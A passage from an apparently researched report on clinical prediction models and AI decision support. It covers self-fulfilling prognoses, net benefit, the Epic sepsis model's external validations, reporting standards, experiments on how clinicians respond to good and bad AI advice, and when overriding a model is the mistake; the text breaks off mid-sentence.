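Poor calibration is also easy to misread. At the invented hospital, the model predicts 40% for the flagged group and 70% die. An engineer who assumes that the patients have changed may update the model to predict 70%. The updated model is perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, and its predictions seem to justify withholding the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the common advice to update a model when its accuracy drifts puts accuracy ahead of patient outcomes.

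These results are limited because few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and most models use many features. The paper leaves those cases to later work and recommends the table only for checking afterwards whether a model adopted without a proper evaluation did harm. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared when treatment effects were moderate, and when treatments helped some patients and harmed others. Some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

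Doctors sometimes give patients less treatment because their prognosis is poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who can receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants because few of them survive, even fewer will survive, and nobody will find out whether later improvements in ECMO could have saved some of them.

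The problem is hardest to detect in coma. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patients die, and the predictions count as correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that some of these patients would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how they died. In the records, they look the same as the patients who would have recovered.

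### Net benefit

Many researchers now report net benefit, which comes closer to a decision than AUC or calibration does. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Of n patients, TP (true positives) is the number with a predicted risk above the threshold p who had the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number above it who did not. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the ratio of harm to benefit from the ovarian tumour example. At a threshold of 8% it is 0.087, so one true positive counts as much as about 11 or 12 false positives.

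The pneumonia cohort had 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them with asthma, and the hospital admitted anyone with an estimated risk above 8%. The unedited model admits the 9,000 patients without asthma, of whom 990 died and 8,010 survived. Its net benefit is

990/10,000 − 8,010/10,000 × 0.087 ≈ 0.029.

Admitting everyone adds the asthmatic patients, of whom 60 died and 940 survived under the care they received:

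1,050/10,000 − 8,950/10,000 × 0.087 ≈ 0.027.

The unedited model scores better, although following it would raise deaths among the asthmatic patients from 60 to 250. The formula counts all 940 survivors as needless admissions, but 190 of them survived only because of the care they got.

Analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is called a decision curve. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) write that a model can be recommended for clinical use if it has the highest benefit across a range of thresholds, which represent preferences. In this cohort, the unedited model has a higher net benefit than admitting everyone or admitting no one at every threshold between 6% and 11%.

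Net benefit therefore depends on two assumptions, that the recorded outcome shows who needed the treatment and that treating any true positive does the same amount of good. The first assumption is safe for ovarian tumours but fails when earlier treatment has changed the outcome. If the calculation used the outcomes the asthmatic patients would have had at home (250 deaths and 750 survivors), admitting them would raise the net benefit by 0.018 instead of lowering it by 0.002. But a hospital that knew those outcomes would already have found the fault.

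### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much a developer's results can differ from those of an outside test, and how much an outside test can still leave unanswered. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It used logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour.

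Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have needed to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

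Much of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and timed their onset by when the clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh thought the two groups had measured different things and that Epic's measure was not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't call its analysis wrong.

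Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. They scored it three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time with an earlier cut-off for the predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
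| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors were treating or testing for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered fluids, antibiotics or a relevant test before the patient met the criteria, so a model that uses those orders as inputs can score well without giving doctors new information. The survival models that relied on the hour of a blood test had the same fault. The earlier predictions were also based on less data, which probably explains some of the drop.

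Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65.

These figures describe the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and can be tuned on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC also fell much less than the first version's when the study counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, ranging from 0.80 to 0.90. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the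 second version, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the first.

The number of alerts remains a problem. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the same version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction did, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

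The 2026 test was also partly self-fulfilling. Its definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as a case. An alert that prompted those orders could turn a borderline patient into a recorded case and make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version and that all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

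### From accurate alerts to better outcomes

Neither validation study was designed to show whether patients did better. An accurate alert changes an outcome only if it arrives before the clinician would have acted anyway, the clinician acts on it, and acting earlier helps. A plausible, well-validated model can fail to meet any of these conditions.

Judging by the 2021 study, the first version had little room to help. The model flagged only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If an alert would have saved 1 in 20 of those 183, a generous assumption, that is about nine lives in 38,455 hospital stays, with alerts in 6,971 of those stays. Even a large trial could easily miss an effect of that size, and the false alarms might do enough harm elsewhere to cancel it.

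A model with a good AUC can also fail because its alerts come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. The second Epic version's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that point, depending on the site, and at two of the four sites the median was under five hours. But sepsis is easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward. The alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors at the four sites actually ordered treatment, so some of them probably did give doctors new information.

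After the study by Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson defended the model by telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had tested it in clinical settings with different workflows and had published positive effects on patients. Effects on patients are the right kind of evidence to cite, and they could be positive even if the model's AUC is modest, since a hospital may pair the alerts with a better way of responding to them. For the same reason, a good result in one hospital may not carry over to another that installs only the software.

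van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test. The researchers randomly choose which clinicians get access to the model, then compare the outcomes of their patients with those of the other clinicians' patients. A simple comparison of a hospital before and after it installs a model is weaker, because other policies change over the same period. The trial tests the model, the threshold, the clinicians' responses and the treatment together. If it finds no benefit, the researchers still have to work out which of these failed.

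### What the reporting standards ask for

Journals and reviewers rely on several checklists for studies of this kind. Much of what the checklists cover would have helped with the first Epic model, but they mostly don't cover the effect on patients, which other kinds of study measure.

TRIPOD is the main guideline for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model. The original 2015 statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, says that it is not intended for studies of how using a model affects doctors' behaviour or patients' health. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance to cover machine learning but is still a standard for reporting. A full account of the patients, their treatment and the statistics helps a reader notice that a model learned from patients who all received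 intensive care, but a model that harms patients can still be reported well. The 2026 Epic study followed TRIPOD+AI and states that it was not designed to measure the effect on mortality.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It has 34 questions, 16 on how the developers built the model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used the tool. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, reviewers check whether each predictor would be available when clinicians intend to use the model, and how and when the researchers measured the outcome. Both checks matter for a sepsis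 model that uses antibiotic orders as an input and billing codes as a label.

The four domains would be less useful for assessing the flag that led the hypothetical hospital to withhold treatment, because none of them covers what happens to patients when a hospital starts acting on the score. The flag's predictor was available in time, its outcome was death, and its AUC was correctly calculated.

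DECIDE-AI comes closest because it is a guideline for reporting early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, in which clinicians use the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite it when they suggest smaller clinical studies where a cluster trial isn't feasible. Such a study can show whether clinicians follow the advice and where it goes wrong, but it will usually be too small to show a difference in deaths.

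Regulators' guidance on monitoring models in use has a similar gap. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' reading, the American and European medicines agencies ask developers to monitor mostly how well a model predicts. They suggest that hospitals may sometimes also need to track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, including in subgroups chosen in advance. At the invented hospital, a count of deaths in the flagged group would have shown the rise from 40 to 70 that appeared as an improvement in the AUC.

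## How clinicians accept, change or reject advice in experiments

If a system's own scores can fail to show harmful advice, patients depend on clinicians to reject that advice while still accepting good advice. A doctor who rejects 80% of bad recommendations can tell them from good ones if she rejects only 20% of the good ones, but not if she rejects 80% of those too. Several research groups have studied how clinicians respond to advice of varying quality, mostly with written cases or simulated patients. Their results conflict, partly because "bad advice" meant something different in each experiment.

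### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston hospital and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud on a video call while working through four real sepsis cases, the first without advice and the rest with it. For each patient, they chose whether to raise, lower or maintain fluids and vasopressors.

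Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice, and it changed none of their 21 decisions. Three either followed each recommendation completely or dismissed it, and mostly followed it when they were unsure. Two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve did what the researchers call negotiating, which meant accepting one drug but not the other, or changing the dose or timing. One doctor had no real objection to a small dose of norepinephrine, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug a couple of hours later if the fluids didn't work.

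The clinicians chose the same action as the system for both drugs about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. Agreement with the choice that most senior physicians had made unaided fell from 63% without the advice to 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the senior physicians' choice, only six fully matched the system's advice. The advice seems to have led clinicians to change their decisions more often than to follow it, although the study was too small for any of these differences to be statistically significant.

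The study can't show whether the advice clinicians rejected was right, because the researchers deliberately picked cases in which the system departed from usual practice, and nobody knows which treatment was better. They noticed that each clinician tended to trust or doubt the system to the same degree for every patient, which is a poor way to separate good advice from bad. Some objections were to the software's design. The third of its five fluid levels was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, to see whether more fluid would help.

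### Improving on poor advice

Three years later, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, ran a larger experiment that had a standard for judging treatment decisions. They used a different model, which finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's, groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment the patients received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. Relying on past death rates makes the model vulnerable to confounding by indication. If doctors mostly stop these treatments when patients are recovering, stopping them will look safe. The paper's sample screen shows advice to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors, labelled as low risk.

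The researchers first scored the model on the records of 6,928 patients, using a form of importance sampling. Survival counted as 15 points and death as -15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. On this scale, the model's policy value exceeded the clinicians' by 2.97 points (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). If the whole difference came from survival, it would mean roughly 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is hard to believe.

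The advantage disappeared in complicated cases. Among the 2,767 patients for whom the viable treatments varied widely, the model's value was 1.43 lower than the clinicians' (interval −4.21 to 1.83). That difference was not significant, but the model did significantly worse relative to the clinicians than it did among the other patients. The pattern was similar for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. There was no such drop among patients with the most severe organ failure, so the model apparently did worse with complicated patients than with very sick ones.

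The researchers wrote six difficult cases based on real patients. Five intensive care specialists, who had not seen the model's output, rated the 14 to 16 possible treatment plans for each case from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). A plan with the highest rating for its case counted as optimal. In late 2025, each of 228 American critical care physicians chose plans for four to six of the cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three kinds of advice, but withheld it on one randomly chosen case.

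| Advice shown | Physicians who chose an optimal plan | If they had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% is large, but it is weak evidence that the advice helped, because physicians who ignored the advice would presumably have scored about 47%. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% is a fairer measure, and it was not significant (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, was also unconvincing (odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.89 to 1.67). An additional analysis that counted "good enough" plans and adjusted for the quality of the advice did find a significant benefit. Physicians clearly did better than the advice they received, and the advice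 may have helped them a little.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice. How often they chose a neighbouring plan did differ. The possible plans form a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A neighbouring plan matches the recommendation on one treatment and is one step away on the other. For example, if the advice is one vasopressor and no fluid, one vasopressor with up to a litre of fluid is a neighbour.

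The share of physicians who chose a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also far more likely than distant ones to be optimal.

One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, whose blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid. Physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The model could not have suggested this plan, because none of its 12 options was conditional.

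Sivaraman and colleagues think that unexpected advice led physicians to reassess the patient and then move partway towards the advice. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, five of them in the group with a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

Much of the same pattern could arise even if no physician recognised poor advice. Suppose some physicians move one step towards any recommendation, good or poor. Those who would have chosen a neighbouring plan then choose the recommended one, and those who would have chosen a plan two steps away choose a neighbouring one. Unaided physicians were already close to the good advice and further from the poor advice, so this habit would make neighbouring choices less common when the advice was good and more common when it was poor.

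The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on only six cases. The 31.8% figure implies that the single recommendation was optimal in about two of them. Moving one step also helped because the poor advice happened to be next to a good plan. If it had been far from one, a compromise could easily have made the decision worse.

The other two kinds of advice, which offered several options or only warned against bad ones, were less useful. Physicians who saw options to consider chose the listed plans more often even when those plans were poor (17.8%, compared with 1.8% unaided). When the system wrongly warned against a good plan, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected both kinds of advice to leave physicians freer to use their own judgement. Some participants complained that the system presented opposing options with similar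 confidence, and 23 said they would rather know what to do than what to avoid.

The expert ratings are a reasonable but imperfect standard. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their individual ratings were too far apart. Most participants worked at university hospitals, and all had agreed to take part in a study about AI, so other doctors may respond differently.

### Dangerous doses on a simulated ward

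Physicians seem better at spotting advice that is obviously dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward in London with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six sepsis patients and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing the AI's advice. They then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

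The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Each physician received six recommendations, four of them safe and two unsafe because they involved extreme doses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the advice.

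This is good evidence of selective rejection, at least for extreme errors. The physicians' own prescriptions tell a less reassuring story. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

The influence score measures how far a physician moves from their initial dose towards the recommended one, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it. A physician who first prescribes 0.10 units of vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 scores 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician could therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still move towards it, and the same score means a bigger change in dose when the recommendation is extreme. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared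 with 0.01 after safe advice.

Colleagues might have caught some of these changes. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, and the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked. But in one of the unsafe scenarios each physician faced, the nurse followed a script to try to change the physician's mind, and two junior physicians who had decided to stop the unsafe advice then agreed to let it go ahead.

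The conditions favoured catching errors. The physicians were under no time pressure, the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the system on current patients, and the bad doses were extreme by design. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the share of unsafe advice that physicians stopped. Physicians would probably catch fewer of the subtler faults in the 2026 sepsis cases.

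### Wrong labels and the evidence against them

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from their patients' outcomes that an AI system was wrong. Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups responded identically. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

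| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Patients treated: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, from 0 to 100: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and at the end they still thought the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. In the second experiment they also believed a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public.

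In the first experiment, following the labels helped to make them look true. At the average treatment rates, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. The expected number of recoveries was then

27 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 ≈ 19.5 in the "highly sensitive" group, and

17 × 0.7 + 13 × 0.2 ≈ 14.5 in the other group.

A physician who simply compared recoveries would conclude that the system was right, although the only difference was the treatment she had given. This is confounding by treatment again, in a single doctor's experience. To find the mistake, she would have had to compare treated patients with other treated patients.

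That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment about 21 of 30 patients in each group could expect to recover with or without treatment. But the physician treated twice as many patients in the "highly sensitive" group, so she would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment there and about eight in the other group. If she remembered the recoveries and forgot how many patients she had treated, the labels would still seem right to her. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often tended to rate it as more effective.

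These experiments probably overstate how helpless physicians are in practice. The disease and the drug were imaginary, so the participants couldn't use medical knowledge, and nobody had told them whether the system was tested or experimental. Also, no group treated patients without labels. People often believe a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway, so only the difference between the two ratings clearly comes from the labels, not the general overestimate.

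### Whether explanations help

Developers often hope that explanations will help clinicians recognise bad advice. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues that tested this. Primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin diseases alongside an AI prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the system's confidence, while others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or an explanation written by a large language model.

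The language model's explanations persuaded lay people whether the explanations were right or wrong, and vague ones persuaded them more. Lay people still became more accurate overall, because the system was usually right. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the physicians, who did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. According to Xu, the groups differed because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the system against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

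The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder job of listing possible diseases. Zewe's article also gives no sample sizes or error rates, which makes it hard to judge how resistant the physicians were. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a less reassuring earlier study, *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021), on the risk that clinicians rely too heavily on poor advice.

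Physicians in the simulated ward did not appear to use explanations to investigate dangerous advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians whose eyes the equipment could track. These physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. That difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. They also did not look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice.

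The clinicians nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 4, and the ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier vignette study by the same group, also found that self-reported usefulness was a poor guide to behaviour.

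In the 2023 sepsis study, showing 24 clinicians a chart of the measurements behind the advice raised their ratings of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but they followed it no more often. Explanations also tended to make cases feel harder. One clinician was puzzled that the chart featured a kidney measurement instead of the central venous pressure, and spent extra effort guessing where the advice had come from. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, likewise found that more explanation did not always improve trust or performance among 28 clinicians involved in diagnosing breast cancer.

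Explanations of AI advice have had their best results in dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that explains its diagnoses in words and marks the relevant part of the image. Dermatologists trusted it more than a conventional system and felt more confident in their own diagnoses, but were not significantly more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, in which explanations improved accuracy compared with predictions alone. Experienced dermatologists benefited as much as others.

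Explanations may have worked better in dermatology because dermatologists can check them by looking. They can see whether a border is irregular, whereas an intensive care doctor has no comparable way to check why a low kidney measurement should favour fluids over vasopressors. But higher average accuracy does not prove that doctors became more selective about which advice they accepted. If a system is usually right, an explanation that merely makes doctors agree with it more often will also raise their accuracy.

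### Why the results differ

Clinicians seem to need some knowledge of their own to compare with the advice. The physicians in the sepsis and skin studies had such knowledge, while those treating an imaginary disease did not. Beyond that, years of experience made little difference. On the simulated ward, junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior physicians stopped 83%, though the juniors asked for help much more often. In the 2023 sepsis study, the two clinicians who always accepted part of the advice were both senior physicians.

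Clinicians' chances of catching an error also depend on whether it is visible in the patient at hand. A large dose of vasopressor for someone with high blood pressure contradicts the reading on the monitor. Nothing about any individual patient contradicted the false sensitivity labels, so clinicians could have exposed them only by comparing dozens of patients. A doctor at the bedside would therefore have a fair chance of catching a sepsis policy that withholds treatment while blood pressure collapses. She would be much less likely to notice that a score trained on costs understates the needs of Black patients, since each score may look plausible by itself.

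The format and timing of the advice could explain some of the remaining differences. On the simulated ward, physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the recommendation. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, participants saw the label first. Xu and colleagues found that users deferred more to the system when they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis, and Zewe's article suggests asking users for their own hypothesis first. That seems sensible, but the sepsis and drug experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much the order mattered.

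Immediate, accurate feedback did not stop the physicians in the drug experiments from making mistakes. Feedback in clinical practice is usually worse. An intensive care doctor may wait days to learn whether a patient survives, by which time she has made dozens of other decisions, and she never sees what would have happened under the treatment she rejected. Hospitals therefore can't assume that staff will discover a system's faults just by using it.

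None of these experiments measured patient outcomes. The sepsis studies used written cases or a mannequin, and a computer program determined which simulated patients recovered. A plan that experts rate highly may not save more lives, and a physician who catches a dangerous dose in a quiet simulation may miss one at the end of a night shift.

A trial on real patients would have to record more than whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor who gave fluids first and planned to add norepinephrine two hours later would count as rejecting it, although she might eventually give everything the system had recommended. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore call for measures of partial and delayed acceptance. Without them, a hospital could record an override even though the advice had changed the treatment.

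## When the clinician's rejection is the mistake

The doctors who rejected the asthma rule trusted their medical knowledge over the data, and they were probably right. But doctors have also trusted medical beliefs that turned out to be false, and patients have died because of it. A clinician who rejects good advice for a bad reason may feel just as sure as one who has caught a dangerous error, so her confidence is weak evidence that she is right.

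### Beliefs that trials overturned

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical theory should not overrule tested results. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know nearly all the forces acting on it, but doctors rarely understand a disease that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. A persuasive theory about how breast cancer spreads led surgeons to remove as much tissue as they could, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

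If medical theory is this unreliable, a clinician who rejects a well-tested recommendation because she can't see why it would work is relying on the weaker evidence. London adds that the clinician's own judgement is often opaque, since doctors weigh a patient's features in ways they can't fully explain. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", unless there is some assurance that patients gain enough in other ways.

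The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is probably the best illustration. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent these deaths. CAST enrolled about 1,500 heart attack survivors whose extra beats had responded to one of the drugs, and randomly assigned them to keep taking it or to take a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

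Doctors once mistakenly withheld beta-blockers from patients with heart failure. These drugs block the effect of adrenaline on the heart, and a failing heart seems to depend on adrenaline to keep pumping, so textbooks warned against using them. Swedish doctors reported in 1975 that seven patients with heart failure had improved on beta-blockers, but most cardiologists remained unconvinced for another two decades. Then a trial called CIBIS-II randomly assigned 2,647 patients with heart failure to the beta-blocker bisoprolol or a placebo. Of those on bisoprolol, 11.8% died, compared with 17.3% of those on the placebo. The textbooks' warning had some basis, because a full dose given at once can make a patient worse. The trial's doctors started with a low dose and raised it slowly.

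An obvious objection is that randomised trials overturned these beliefs, whereas most medical AI systems have learned from records. A model trained on records from the 1980s might well have recommended the drugs that CAST discredited. Extra heartbeats do predict death, and the CAST researchers later found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress tended to live longer regardless of treatment. A model could therefore have wrongly attributed their survival to the drug. For heart failure, the records would have contained too few patients on beta-blockers for a model to learn much.

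London's position is compatible with this reply. He wants developers to test a system against standard care in prospective trials, and hospitals to use it only for the decisions on which it was tested. He describes the asthma model as actuarially correct and thinks it could help find patients who need more than standard care, but he doesn't expect it to show how changing a patient's care would change the outcome. His argument therefore gives little support to a sepsis policy whose only evidence is a value estimated from old records. Some philosophers also use his phrase against him, arguing that preferring the most accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice, because a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes do more for patients' health.

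How much weight an objection based on physiology deserves therefore depends on the evidence behind the recommendation. Such an objection is weak against a good trial in similar patients, but it may well be better evidence than the output of a model that has learned only from records.

### Formulas and broken legs

Psychologists have long argued about when an expert should overrule a formula. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started much of the debate, gave the example of a formula that puts the chance of a professor going to the cinema tonight at 90%. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, they should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him from going.

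A clinician may have heard from a patient that he stopped taking his tablets a week ago, or may know that a dose recommendation was based on another patient's blood test. The clinician is then right to reject the advice, even if the system is excellent on average.

People find too many broken legs. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Two of its 20 errors involve a real broken leg, and a clinician who overrides only those two raises the score to 82. If she also overrides 18 other predictions for reasons that seem good but are unrelated to the formula's errors, she reverses about 15 correct predictions and the score drops to about 71. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden predictions are wrong, which is hard to achieve when the formula is usually right.

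In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula or other mechanical rule. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. Experience didn't remove the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

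These studies are about predictions, though, and many of them come from psychology. They are good evidence against a doctor's belief that she can estimate a patient's risk of death better than a sound model can, but much weaker evidence about whether the patient should get a particular treatment.

### Advice that doctors discarded

Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied advice that did rest on trials. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause blood clots that lead to strokes, and guidelines use a simple score to decide who should take anticoagulants. In a 2020 paper, the researchers used data from randomised trials to estimate which patients benefit most, then looked at patients whose doctors had departed from the guidelines. Measurable differences in benefit didn't justify the departures, and stricter adherence would have prevented more strokes. Some doctors may have had good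 reasons that nobody recorded, such as a patient's refusal. But if most departures had rested on knowledge of who would benefit, some of those differences in benefit should have shown up in the trial data.

Radiologists also seem to give AI predictions too little weight. In an experiment that Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses, because the radiologists underweighted the AI's information relative to their own.

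An invented example shows what underweighting does. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. The AI flags the image, and such a flag is six times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If w is the weight she gives the flag, her new odds are

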